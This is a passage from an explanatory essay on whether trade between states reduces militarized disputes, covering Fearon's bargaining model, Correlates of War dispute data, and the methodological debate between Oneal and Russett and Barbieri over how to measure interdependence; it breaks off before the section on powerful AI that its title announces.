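# Does trade prevent war? The evidence from states, and what it says about a powerful AI

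## How researchers study trade and war

The commercial peace is the claim that trade between countries lowers the chance that they fight. The idea is much older than the statistical studies of it. Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "the natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace", because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one to buy and the other to sell. Kant, in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), put more weight on rulers' need for money, which he thought pushed them to keep the peace "without any moral urge". The English writer Norman Angell extended the argument to the whole financial system in *The Great Illusion* (1909). Angell argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contract, so a conqueror who plundered a rich neighbour would bring down the credit on which the conqueror's own prosperity depended.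 He concluded that war is futile, even for the winner. He is often remembered as having declared war impossible shortly before 1914, but he had already rejected that reading in a 1913 preface.

Scholars began to test these ideas on data in the 1970s, according to *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001). Most of the tests concern trade in goods between pairs of countries, so they suit Montesquieu's version of the claim better than Angell's, which was mainly about finance.

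### How trade could change the risk of war

The opportunity cost of war is what a state would lose by fighting, including lost trade. The more two countries trade, the more they would lose in a war, and the more reason they have to settle. This is the most common explanation for the commercial peace, though the trade figures probably overstate the loss. Williams notes in *The Trading Peace*, a chapter of an online course, that trade often returns to its old level soon after a war and never quite stops during one. Industrial economies can also get some of the lost goods elsewhere.

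Dependence may also make a country vulnerable, an idea the economist Albert Hirschman developed in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Eichengreen (2026) summarises Hirschman's "influence effect", a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Hirschman's example was Germany in the 1930s, which, according to the journal American Affairs, deliberately sought control over the trade of smaller and weaker states. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, went further and argued that such vulnerability leads to conflict. In *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Luck and Meissner (2026) defend the view that trade promotes peace but concede that countries can exploit each other's dependence. They cite Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 and China's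 tightening of export licences for rare earths since 2023.

Governments can also use economic ties to communicate. A government that wants a rival to take its threats seriously can cut off trade or pull money out of the rival's banks. If this also hurts the government itself, it is a costly signal of resolve, because a bluffer would not accept the harm. Gartzke and colleagues think such signaling explains more of the peace between trading states than opportunity cost does.

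### The bargaining model of war

These mechanisms are easier to compare within the bargaining model of war, which much of the literature takes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why wars happen at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments would both do better to agree on its likely result in advance and skip the fighting. To explain a war, researchers have to show what stopped the governments from reaching such an agreement.

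Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than 50. B would rather settle if it gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides. This is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. If A were stronger, the range would move up but stay the same width.

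The result assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, that neither government likes to gamble, and that the two can divide the prize, with side payments if necessary. Fearon regards these assumptions as mild.

If war also destroys trade worth 15 to each country, fighting costs each side 25 instead of 10, and the range widens to 35 to 85. If dependence is unequal, with the trade worth 5 to A and 25 to B, the range runs from 45 to 95. It is just as wide, but A can now insist on terms that B would otherwise have fought to avoid, which is a simple example of Hirschman's influence effect.

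### Why a wider range does not rule out war

Governments still have to find a deal inside the range and keep to it. One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own army and willingness to fight that the other does not, and it cannot convince the other just by talking, because a weak government also has reason to claim to be strong. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan had a better army and better intelligence than the Russians supposed, but they had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it to them.

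Gartzke and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against the opportunity-cost account. In their example the prize is again 100, but the two sides are equally strong. War costs A 20. It costs B anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows how much. A offers B 30, the least that an average B would accept, and any B with a cost below 20 fights. If each side also gets a benefit of 10 from trade, which war would destroy, B will settle for 10 less. A knows this and lowers its offer to 20, so exactly the same Bs fight as before.

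They present this as a general result for symmetric bargains, but the example depends on A aiming its offer at the average opponent. If A instead picks the offer with the best expected return, it offers 40 with or without trade. Without trade, the quarter of possible Bs with costs below 10 refuse that offer, but with trade none do. Trade also gives A more to lose from a refusal and B more to gain from accepting. So opportunity costs can lower the risk of war even when information is poor, and how much they lower it depends on how governments set their demands.

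The signalling account has some historical support. In 1911 France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, Germany demanded compensation, and war seemed close. French and British investors and banks began to withdraw funds from Germany, a financial crisis followed in September, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. In 1956 the United States began to sell pounds to stop the British and French attack on Egypt, and Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Gartzke and colleagues read both episodes as costly signals that made force unnecessary. But Hirschman's mechanism fits them about as well, because Germany and Britain may have backed down because they needed the money rather than because they learned that their opponents were serious.

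The other obstacle is that no court enforces promises between states, which matters when attacking first brings an advantage. In the earlier example of the territory worth 100, if A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first but only 0.45 when B does, A will not keep to a deal that gives it less than 65, and B will not keep to one that gives A more than 55, so no split is stable. But if each side would also lose 15 in trade by going to war, every split that gives A between 50 and 70 becomes stable.

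A shift in power is harder to deal with. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, the winner of a war would get all of it, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. By attacking now, B can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If B waits, A can hand over all of this year's 100 but cannot commit to being generous later, when war would be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 to B. Waiting therefore brings B at most 180. Trade worth 15 a year would raise this to 250, since B would keep the trade even if A later took the entire territory, but B would still gain more by attacking. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger.

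Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars. Powell (2006) argues that the problem in these cases, too, is that the parties cannot enforce promises.

Theory does not settle how much trade should affect conflict. In *Globalization and Peace*, Schneider and Barbieri (1999) found that the newest formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, or in one case increase it, while much of the statistical work supported a direct link between the two.

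### The dispute records

Researchers usually work with pairs of states, or dyads. Each row of the data is a dyad-year, which is one pair in one year, such as France and Germany in 1960. A hundred countries form 4,950 pairs, so forty years of data come to almost 200,000 rows. Some researchers keep only "politically relevant" pairs, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power, because most other pairs have little occasion to fight.

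For each row they need to know whether the two states clashed. Most take this from the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a record covering 1816 to 2014. A militarized interstate dispute (MID) is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. Coders grade the most hostile act on each side:

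| Level | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No militarized action | The target of a threat makes no military reply |
| 2 | Threat to use force | Threat of a blockade or of war |
| 3 | Display of force | Alert, mobilization, border violation |
| 4 | Use of force | Blockade, seizure, clash, occupation of territory |
| 5 | War | Fighting that kills at least 1,000 military personnel |

Disputes between states are rare, and wars are much rarer. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) has 267,344 observations for 1976 to 2014, each recording how one state acted towards another in a given year. Only 1,178 of them (0.44 per cent) contain a dispute. Of these, 297 reached a display of force, 518 the use of force and 90 the level of war. The 90 count some wars more than once, because a war between coalitions adds an observation for each pair of opponents. The Correlates of War Project divides roughly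 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 into more than 500 such pairs.

A statistical study of "conflict" is therefore mostly a study of threats, seizures and border incidents. Trade might restrain governments from these but do little to prevent a major war, or the reverse, and researchers have few wars to judge from. Gibler and Miller (2023) separate disputes that involve direct acts by one state against another, which are the majority, from those that count only because a government protested, for instance after the seizure of a fishing boat. Countries with a lot of commercial contact may well have more such incidents to protest.

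Coding decisions also make a large difference to the data. Gartzke and colleagues counted only the year in which a dispute began and got 622 dyad-years with a dispute for 1951 to 1985. Earlier researchers, who counted every year of involvement, had 947. Some of the difference came from errors in the older data, which had the Soviet Union and Thailand in dispute over Vietnam from 1964 to 1975, although the Soviet part ended in 1965 and the Thai part began in 1967.

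### What a regression estimates

Data of this kind are not much use for explaining a particular war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) likens that task to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Researchers estimate probabilities instead, most often with a logit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × trade + b₂ × distance + …

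Here p is the probability of a dispute in a dyad-year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Researchers estimate the coefficients that best fit the observed years with and without disputes. If b₁ is negative, pairs that trade more have fewer disputes than pairs that trade less but are alike in the other listed respects. For example, a value of −0.36 means that one more unit of trade multiplies the odds by e^−0.36, or about 0.70. Disputes are so rare that the odds nearly equal the probability, so the risk also falls by about 30 per cent.

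The other variables in the equation are controls. Neighbours trade more and quarrel more than distant countries do, so a researcher who left out distance might conclude that trade causes disputes. Common controls include shared borders, major-power status, alliances, democracy and the balance of power. Controls account only for factors that researchers have thought of and measured. They also can't show whether peace came first and trade followed, so some researchers use instrumental variables, which are outside influences on trade that affect conflict only through trade.

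Researchers have to make many judgements when they set up the equation, including which of several rival measures of interdependence to use. The data are also uneven. In Williams's data for 1950 to 2014, between 35 and 65 per cent of pairs had no trade interdependence at all in a given year, while a few had a great deal. Williams ran the regression four ways. The first used the amount of interdependence and linked more of it to less conflict, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The second compared pairs that had any interdependence with pairs that had none, and the pairs that had some had more conflict. The third ranked the trading pairs by interdependence and showed no clear effect. The fourth used the amount again but allowed each pair its own underlying risk of conflict. It linked more interdependence to less conflict, and the result was statistically significant,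 meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. This was a teaching exercise with few controls, and Williams advises against taking the results seriously, but it shows how easily a researcher could stop at whichever version gives the result they want.

War is also rare, which makes its probability harder to estimate. King and Zeng showed in *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001) that ordinary logit can underestimate the probability of rare events. Their corrections changed the estimated risks by as much as some of the effects other researchers had reported.

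### Relative and absolute risk

If there are 40 disputes in 10,000 dyad-years, the risk of a dispute is 0.4 per cent per dyad-year. If doubling trade reduced the number of disputes to 28, the risk would fall by 30 per cent in relative terms, or 0.12 percentage points in absolute terms. Both figures describe the same 12 disputes, but the effect sounds much larger in relative terms.

Some studies report the relative change in the risk of conflict, and others report the absolute change. Luck and Meissner find that the probability of conflict falls by roughly 30 per cent when trade between two countries doubles. Ito finds that the same doubling lowers the probability by about 0.05 percentage points, and calls this effect not large. However, it is about a tenth of the average risk in Ito's data, which is 0.44 per cent. This comparison is rough, because Ito's estimate applies to pairs of democracies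 and the average covers all pairs of countries.

The practical effect of a relative reduction in risk depends on how high the risk was to begin with. A 30 per cent cut makes almost no difference to two distant countries whose risk of a dispute is one in 10,000 a year. If two hostile neighbours have a 10 per cent annual risk, the same cut lowers it to 7 per cent, which reduces the chance of at least one dispute over a decade from about 65 to about 52 per cent.

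## Oneal and Russett: countries that depend on trade with each other have fewer disputes

The American political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced the best-known statistical evidence for the commercial peace. They came to it from research on the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight one another. *The Liberal Peace* (Oneal, Oneal and colleagues, 1996) took a model that Russett and Zeev Maoz had used to test the democratic peace and added a measure of how much two countries' trade with each other mattered to their economies.

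Oneal and Russett's 1997 paper, *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, covered 1950 to 1985 and linked trade and democracy to fewer disputes. They published two more papers in 1999 and a book, *Triangulating Peace*, in 2001. By then they had extended the data to 1885–1992 and added another influence, the number of intergovernmental organizations that both countries in a pair belong to. Kant had named republican government, commerce and international law as foundations of peace, so researchers often call the combined theory the Kantian peace.

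### The less dependent state sets the risk

Oneal and Russett measure trade dependence as a state's exports to and imports from a partner, added together and divided by the state's GDP. This gives two numbers for each pair, and they use the lower one. If two countries trade $10 billion of goods a year and have GDPs of $1,000 billion and $100 billion, their dependence is 1 per cent and 10 per cent, so the pair scores 1 per cent. They reason that either state can start a dispute alone, so the risk depends mainly on the state with less to lose. They also score each pair's level of democracy by its less democratic member.

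The amount of trade between two countries is the same for both, so the lower number nearly always belongs to the larger economy. A small country and the United States therefore score low as a pair, even if the small country depends heavily on its exports to the United States. Pairs score high when the two countries are of similar size and trade heavily with each other, as Belgium and the Netherlands do.

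The rule is plausible if each government decides separately whether force is worth using. It fits the bargaining model less well, because in that model lopsided trade widens the bargaining range as much as balanced trade of the same total value. Oneal and Russett would expect the pair with lopsided trade to be more dangerous.

### How large the effect is

Oneal and Russett's conference paper *Causes of Peace* (2001) summarises the book's main estimates. They start from a "typical" pair of states and hold constant distance, shared borders, alliances, the balance of power and whether either state is a major power. If both states depend economically on their trade with each other, the annual chance of a dispute is 43 per cent lower. It is 33 per cent lower if the less democratic state is more democratic by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a variable differs across cases), and 24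 per cent lower if the two states share a dense network of organizations.

When all three rise together, the chance falls by 71 per cent. Multiplying the separate estimates gives almost exactly the same result, since 0.57 × 0.67 × 0.76 = 0.29, or 29 per cent of the original chance. In a logit model of rare events, separate effects multiply roughly like this whatever the data, so the 71 per cent is no evidence that trade reduces disputes more among democracies. Oneal and Russett combine the three because they tend to occur together. Democracies trade more with each other, and countries that trade a lot need organizations to manage their dealings.

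Bennett and Stam, two political scientists outside the project, ran twelve versions of the analysis in 2000, with different statistical methods and extra controls. According to Oneal and Russett, trade was associated with significantly less conflict in nine of the twelve. Democracy was associated with significantly less conflict in all twelve, and belonging to the same international organizations in none.

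The data leave out much of the heaviest fighting. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), Oneal and Russett had trade figures for only 61 per cent of pairs of states in 1885–1913 and 1920–38. They left out all but the first year of each world war. Missing figures also removed most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam, and most Arab-Israeli pairs. They think this biases the results against their theory, since most of these pairs fought without trading. They are probably right, but the omissions also mean that their estimates draw very little on the century's largest wars.

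The same paper also reports that in years when the average pair of countries depended more on trade, disputes were rarer, even between countries that traded little with each other. This result disappears for 1885 to 1939 alone, mainly because countries depended more on trade when the First World War broke out than they did between the wars.

### The distributed-lag test

Peace may cause trade rather than the other way round, because firms avoid places where they expect fighting. *Causes of Peace* is mainly an attempt to deal with this problem, using an idea from the economist Clive Granger. Past trade is a plausible cause of peace if disputes can be predicted better from past trade and past disputes together than from past disputes alone.

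Oneal and Russett therefore put seven years of history into the equation. In simplified form it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × trade₁ + … + b₇ × trade₇ + c₁ × dispute₁ + … + c₇ × dispute₇ + …

Here trade₁ is the pair's trade dependence one year earlier, trade₇ is the same measure seven years earlier, and the dispute terms are numbered the same way. The model also includes seven years of values for each of democracy, shared organizations, alliances and relative power. They chose seven because adding disputes from further back did not improve the prediction. The data cover nearly 10,000 pairs and 231,618 dyad-years.

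For their main test, Oneal and Russett counted only fatal disputes, in which at least one soldier died. Newspapers would report a few shots across a border in Western Europe but might miss the same incident in Africa, and deaths are harder to overlook. The restriction also excludes cases such as Peru's seizures of American fishing boats, which count as a use of force in the dispute records although Peru and the United States were never close to war.

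The seven trade coefficients add up to −31.4. To turn this into a risk, Oneal and Russett imagined two neighbouring minor powers with no alliance, no recent disputes and low values for democracy, trade and shared organizations. They then raised each of these three values to a level that only a tenth of neighbouring pairs exceed. For trade, that level is 1.25 per cent of GDP. Raising trade from almost nothing to that level multiplies the odds of a fatal dispute by about e^(−31.4 × 0.0125), or 0.68, so the annual chance falls from .0086 to .0058.

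| Pair of neighbours | Annual chance of a fatal dispute | Annual chance of any dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 0.86% | 2.0% |
| High trade dependence | 0.58% | 1.6% |
| High democracy | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Many shared organizations | 0.49% | 1.6% |
| High on all three | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Among a thousand such pairs, high trade dependence would prevent about three of nine fatal disputes a year. Trade has a smaller and less certain effect on fatal disputes than democracy or shared organizations. If trade had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about three times in a hundred. That probability is about one in a thousand for democracy and shared organizations, and for the effect of trade on disputes of every kind.

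The results partly fit the signalling account. If trading states settled their quarrels by making costly threats, they might have many minor disputes but few deadly ones. Trade reduces fatal disputes by 32 per cent and disputes in general by 22 per cent. But trading states also have fewer minor disputes than other states, so Oneal and Russett conclude that any signalling must happen mostly through diplomacy, before anyone threatens force.

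The test rules out the simplest version of reverse causation, in which a peaceful year leads to more trade the next year but trade has no effect on peace. Including past disputes in the equation also accounts for some of the hostility that researchers can't measure directly. But the test shows only that trade came first. If exporters see two governments becoming friendlier and sign contracts before disputes decline, trade will predict peace without having caused it. Oneal and Russett note that businesses hold back where they see a serious risk of conflict, so businesses do look ahead. They acknowledge this limit, saying that the statistics establish the order of events while "theory provides the causal connection".

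Oneal and Russett also estimated how disputes affect trade. A fatal dispute reduces trade between the two countries by about a third in the following year and by a quarter in the year after that. So peace promotes trade, and a study that measured both in the same year would mix up this effect with the effect of trade on peace.

### Counting quiet years as separate evidence

By the time of this test, critics had already challenged the 1997 paper. It covered 827 politically relevant pairs of states for up to 35 years each, or 20,990 dyad-years in total. In *Beyond Ordinary Logit* (1997; journal version 1998), Beck, Katz and Tucker objected that ordinary logit treats these dyad-years as independent. A pair that was at peace last year will probably be at peace this year, so 35 peaceful years provide much less evidence than 35 independent observations would. Simulations by Beck and Katz suggested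 that researchers who ignore this can understate the uncertainty of their estimates by half or more.

Beck and colleagues correct for this by adding a term for the number of years since the pair's last dispute, or since the data begin if the pair has had none. The regression then compares pairs that have been at peace for equally long. When they applied this to Oneal and Russett's data, the estimated effect of trade shrank to about a fifth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of democracy barely changed.

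They found that trade's only remaining effect was to shorten disputes. This helps explain the original result, because Oneal and Russett had counted each year of a continuing dispute as a new dispute. If trading partners merely ended their disputes sooner, they would appear to have had fewer.

Oneal and Russett replied that the years of peace are partly a result of trade. If trade has kept two countries at peace for twenty years, a regression that compares them only with other pairs at peace for twenty years does not count that effect. Trade also recovers gradually after a dispute, so it rises along with the years of peace, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

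This is a fair objection to the remedy, but leaving out the years of peace creates another problem. Some countries have long been at peace because they have nothing to fight about, and they may trade more for the same reason. Trade would then appear to have caused peace when it had not.

Data from a longer period, 1885 to 1992, provide a better answer. Trade is still associated with significantly fewer disputes in these data when Oneal and Russett use their critics' method. They also stopped relying on repeated years of the same dispute, and *Causes of Peace* counts only the year a dispute begins. The critics won the argument about method, and Buhaug (2005) remarked in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* that studies of this kind were no longer published without a control for time dependence.

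### All pairs or only the relevant ones

The result also depends on which pairs of states are studied. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, reran their critics' models on data for 1950 to 1992. They found that more trade went with fewer disputes among politically relevant pairs, but they found no relationship between trade and peace among all pairs of states.

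There is a good case for the narrower sample. Small countries on different continents rarely fight, but they rarely trade much either, so thousands of such pairs fill the data with examples of peace without trade. Controls for distance should correct for this, but only if researchers have modeled its effect accurately. Most disputes occur among the relevant pairs anyway.

Russett and Oneal then changed the critics' model in stages. They replaced the control for time, switched to measures of trade and proximity they preferred on theoretical grounds, and added estimates for unreported trade. Support for the commercial peace grew as they made these changes. They gave a reason for each one, but they also knew which result they expected, and Williams's four regressions show how much such choices can change the findings. The measure of trade matters especially. Oneal and Russett say it explains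 most of their disagreement with Katherine Barbieri, who found more disputes among close trading partners.

However, the effect also appears when the irrelevant pairs are included. Oneal and Russett used all pairs with available data in *Causes of Peace*, and so did Bennett and Stam in their twelve tests, most of which supported the effect. The critics' finding of no effect among all pairs is specific to the decades after 1950 and to how they set up the equation.

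### Comparing each pair with itself

In 2001 Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon raised a more basic objection in *Dirty Pool*. India and Pakistan, unlike the United States and Canada, have a history of hostility that the usual controls do not capture. If old enemies trade little and fight often, a regression will overstate how much trade reduces disputes. Green, Kim and Yoon proposed giving each pair of countries its own constant, known as a fixed effect, so that the regression tests only whether the same pair has fewer disputes in the years when it trades more. With this change, neither trade nor democracy significantly reduced disputes between 1951 and 1992.

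The method has a severe drawback when disputes are rare. If a pair never had a dispute, its own constant fits its record perfectly, leaving nothing for trade to explain, so the pair drops out. King (2001), in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, counted 2,877 such pairs among the 3,075 in the data. Of the remaining 198, 116 had only one dispute in the whole period.

Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, sided with Oneal and Russett on this point, although they had led the earlier criticism. They give a medical example. Suppose that over five years half of the people with a certain gene develop cancer, but only a tenth of those without it do. The gene clearly matters. A researcher who used fixed effects would discard everyone who stayed healthy. Everyone left in the sample would have developed cancer, with or without the gene, so the researcher would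 probably conclude that the gene is irrelevant.

In *Clear and Clean* (2001), Oneal and Russett replied to critics who had used fixed effects, a method that compares each pair of countries only with itself over time. They argued that trade, democracy and disputes vary too little within each pair over four decades for the method to work. When they applied it to 1886–1992, both trade and democracy were again associated with fewer disputes. They had reported a similar test two years earlier in *The Kantian Peace*. The method removed 129,092 observations, and trade remained significant in the other 20,289.

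This evidence is stronger than it may seem, because it comes from pairs that did fight and so cannot reflect a simple contrast between friends and enemies. But a fixed effect removes only the differences between pairs that stay constant. France and Germany were much more hostile in 1890 than in 1990, and such changes over a century could drive both trade and disputes. King similarly argues that using the longer data requires assuming that one model fits the whole period, which is harder to defend.

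King, who reviewed the dispute for the journal, concluded that Green, Kim and Yoon had found a serious problem but no workable solution. Researchers need a measure of the missing influence, such as historical animosity. Until they have one, King advises them to work out whether leaving it out is likely to make their estimates too high or too low. King does this for democracy and finds that ordinary regressions probably overstate its benefits. The same reasoning applies to trade, so the 43 per cent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

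### Prediction

Fixed effects control for differences between pairs, but pairs also affect one another. A state that attacks one neighbour may soon be in dispute with that neighbour's allies, and an aggressive government may quarrel with five countries in the same year for the same reason. Ordinary regression treats those five disputes as independent events.

Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007), in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, built a model that allows for such connections. They also tested how well it predicted cases that they had not used to estimate it, which guards against fitting a model to accidents in one set of data. Geographical closeness and the links between disputes accounted for much of the pattern that earlier researchers had attributed to Kant's three influences. Trade, democracy and shared organizations lost most of their statistical power and did not help much with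 prediction, although pairs of democracies still had a lower risk.

Trade could reduce conflict even if it is a weak predictor of disputes. If it lowers the annual chance of a fatal dispute from 0.86 to 0.58 per cent, the best forecast in either case is that there won't be one. The loss of statistical power is more damaging, because it suggests that the hundreds of thousands of rows contain far less independent evidence than their number implies, and that Oneal and Russett were too confident in their estimates.

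Because countries are linked to one another, Han Dorussen and Hugh Ward (a different Ward) added measures of the whole trade network to Russett and Oneal's model in *Trade networks and the Kantian peace* (2010). They found that indirect ties, through shared trading partners, are also associated with less conflict. This supports a broader version of the commercial peace, but it does not show that the original estimates hold in a model that treats disputes as connected.

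Russett also defended the predictive value of the Kantian influences in *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, written with Lagazio. They used a neural network, which can pick up combinations of influences that a standard regression misses. For the Cold War, it correctly classified 82 per cent of disputes and 72 per cent of peaceful cases, and trade was one of its stronger inputs. For earlier years, its accuracy was about 65 per cent. This is much better than guessing, but disputes are so rare that a government could not rely on the network's warnings. If four pairs of states in a hundred have a dispute in a given year, a network with the Cold War accuracy would catch about three of them and raise 27 false alarms.

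## Barbieri: close trading partners have more disputes

*The Liberal Peace*, which first added trade to Russett and Maoz's model, appeared in the Journal of Peace Research in 1996. The next article in the same issue, Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Barbieri studied pairs of states from 1870 to 1938 and found that the closest trading partners were the most likely to have militarized disputes.

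The data contain 14,341 dyad-years, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Barbieri controlled for shared borders, democracy, alliances and the balance of power. The sample averages about 208 pairs of countries a year, although a world of only forty countries would have 780. It leaves out most pairs with no recorded trade, so the study probably compares pairs that traded a little with pairs that traded a lot, more than it compares pairs that traded with pairs that did not.

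### Salience, symmetry and interdependence

Barbieri measures how much state A depends on state B by A's trade share, which is A's trade with B divided by A's total trade. The obvious alternative was to divide by national income, but few countries other than the major powers have usable income figures from before the Second World War, and Barbieri thought that relying on those figures would bias the results.

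The two trade shares then go into three measures for the pair:

salience = √(share of A × share of B)

symmetry = 1 − |share of A − share of B|

interdependence = salience × symmetry

Salience is high when the trade matters to both countries. Symmetry is high when it matters equally to both, even if they hardly trade. Interdependence is high only when salience and symmetry are both high.

If two countries each do 10 per cent of their trade with the other, their salience is 0.10, their symmetry is 1 and their interdependence is 0.10. In a second pair, one country does 50 per cent of its trade with the other, which does 2 per cent of its trade with the first. Salience is again 0.10, but symmetry falls to 0.52 and interdependence to 0.052.

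In the dissertation *A Little Bit Louder Now*, Hauser (2006) objects that a middling interdependence score is ambiguous. The lopsided pair above gets the same 0.052 as two countries that each do about 5 per cent of their trade with the other. This is less of a problem in Barbieri's full model, which also includes salience and symmetry as separate variables, because their values differ between the two pairs. But the three coefficients are still hard to interpret one at a time.

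### More disputes, but no more wars

Trade was most likely to go with peace when the two countries depended on each other. Even then, only low to moderate interdependence reduced the chance of a dispute, while extensive interdependence raised it. The risk was greatest at extreme levels, whether or not the dependence was mutual.

Barbieri found no effect on wars, but the data included only 14 wars, so only a very large effect would have shown up. If the closest trading partners made up a tenth of the sample, we would expect them to have one or two wars if trade made no difference and about three if it doubled their risk. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The finding is therefore weak evidence that trade leaves the risk of war unchanged.

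Still, trade might produce more disputes without more wars. One reason could be that closer contact brings more minor incidents. Hauser describes another, proposed by the political scientist James Morrow. If trade makes a country less willing to fight, its partner may notice and threaten it more often, expecting it to give in. Trade would then encourage threats while making each one less likely to end in fighting. Morrow concludes that trade could either increase or reduce conflict overall.

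Barbieri's book *The Liberal Illusion* (2002) extended the analysis to 1992 and added Beck, Katz and Tucker's control for years of peace. The main result held both before the Second World War and during the Cold War. According to Hauser's summary, the book also found that disputes between countries that traded more were more likely to escalate to war, but also more likely to end in a negotiated settlement, and that they killed fewer soldiers. The escalation result goes further than the 1996 article, which had found no link between trade and war.

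Barbieri found more conflict between close trading partners, but she also found that individual countries with high trade openness, meaning total trade divided by GDP, were less likely to get into conflicts.

### Trade share and trade dependence can rank pairs in opposite order

Oneal and Russett divide trade with a partner by GDP, and Barbieri divides it by total trade. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, argue that this difference is enough to explain why the two sides disagree. A simple identity connects the measures:

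trade with B / GDP = (trade with B / total trade) × (total trade / GDP)

In other words, trade dependence equals trade share times trade openness. Two countries that trade with B show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Country A | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total trade | 100 | 800 |
| Trade with B | 50 | 80 |
| Trade share | 50% | 10% |
| Trade openness | 10% | 80% |
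| Trade dependence | 5% | 8% |

A has the larger trade share and C has the larger trade dependence. If A has more disputes with B than C does, a researcher will find that interdependence goes with conflict when measured by trade share and with peace when measured by trade dependence, even though both calculations are correct.

Gartzke and Li find this pattern in the real data, where countries with high trade shares tend to be less open, as A is. In their regressions, a higher trade share raises the chance that a dispute begins, while higher dependence and openness both lower it. Barbieri's measure may therefore have reflected the effect of being closed to trade, which is almost the opposite of what it was meant to measure.

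Which measure is better depends on how trade is supposed to prevent war. If it does so by making war expensive, the size of the loss matters, and trade dependence comes closer to measuring that. A could lose trade worth at most 5 per cent of its GDP, and C could lose 8 per cent. Oneal and Russett make this argument against trade share. A country may do most of its trade with one partner, but if it trades very little, the prospect of losing that trade will hardly restrain it.

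But the loss also depends on whether a country can find other partners. C already does 720 of its 800 in trade with other countries and might redirect much of the remaining 80, while A would have to replace half of its trade. Peterson and Thies, in *Supplemental Appendix for "Beyond Ricardo"*, treat Barbieri's salience as a rough measure of how hard it is to find other partners, because countries that make up much of each other's trade have fewer alternatives. Salience is also closer to Hirschman's concern that a country might be trapped in trade with a dominant partner. Neither measure accounts for what is traded, and a large trade in shoes may be easier to replace than a small one in oil.

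### The argument over openness

If leaving out openness explains Barbieri's result, the result should disappear once the equation includes it. Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, added openness and found that interdependence between two countries was still associated with more conflict. They also argued that Gartzke and Li had tested measures that were not comparable with Barbieri's and did not properly describe pairs of countries. They agreed with Gartzke and Li, however, that openness promotes peace.

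A little algebra shows why their test is a good one. Suppose that the log-odds of a dispute depend on trade share and openness:

b × ln(share) + c × ln(openness)

Since ln(dependence) = ln(share) + ln(openness), the same equation can be written as:

b × ln(dependence) + (c − b) × ln(openness)

Share and dependence now have the same coefficient, b, so their effects cannot have opposite signs once openness is held constant. If Barbieri and Peters are right, then, the choice between GDP and total trade does not fully explain the disagreement. The actual regressions are messier, because they combine two countries' figures and do not all use logarithms. In *All's Well That Ends Well* (2003), Gartzke and Li replied that Barbieri and Peters got their result by omitting relevant variables from the model.

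Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, accepted the identity but thought that Gartzke and Li had inferred too much from it. A high trade share does not generally mean that a country is cut off from world trade. If a country's total trade stays the same, it can raise its share with one partner only by trading less with others, so an apparent effect of trade share is really an effect of switching partners. Hegre also suspected that openness was a proxy for size, since small countries usually trade more relative to their GDP.

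Gartzke and Li (2005) conceded in *Mistaken Identity* that trade share and trade dependence need not be negatively related. They then controlled for the size of both economies and found that openness still reduced conflict.

Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, took the exchange as support for the commercial peace. Using all pairs of states, Oneal estimated that raising trade dependence by one standard deviation lowers the risk of a fatal dispute by 62 per cent, and that the same increase in openness lowers it by 25 per cent. Barbieri would dispute the first figure but not the direction of the second, which is the only result with the same sign in both camps' regressions.

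The choice of measure probably explains a good part of the disagreement. When Russett and Oneal put their own measure into Barbieri's equations, the signs and significance of the trade variables changed. But according to Hauser, *The Liberal Illusion* also tested a GDP-based measure very similar to Oneal and Russett's and still linked interdependence to more conflict. The rest of the disagreement must therefore come from the data or the other variables.

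### The period and the choice of pairs

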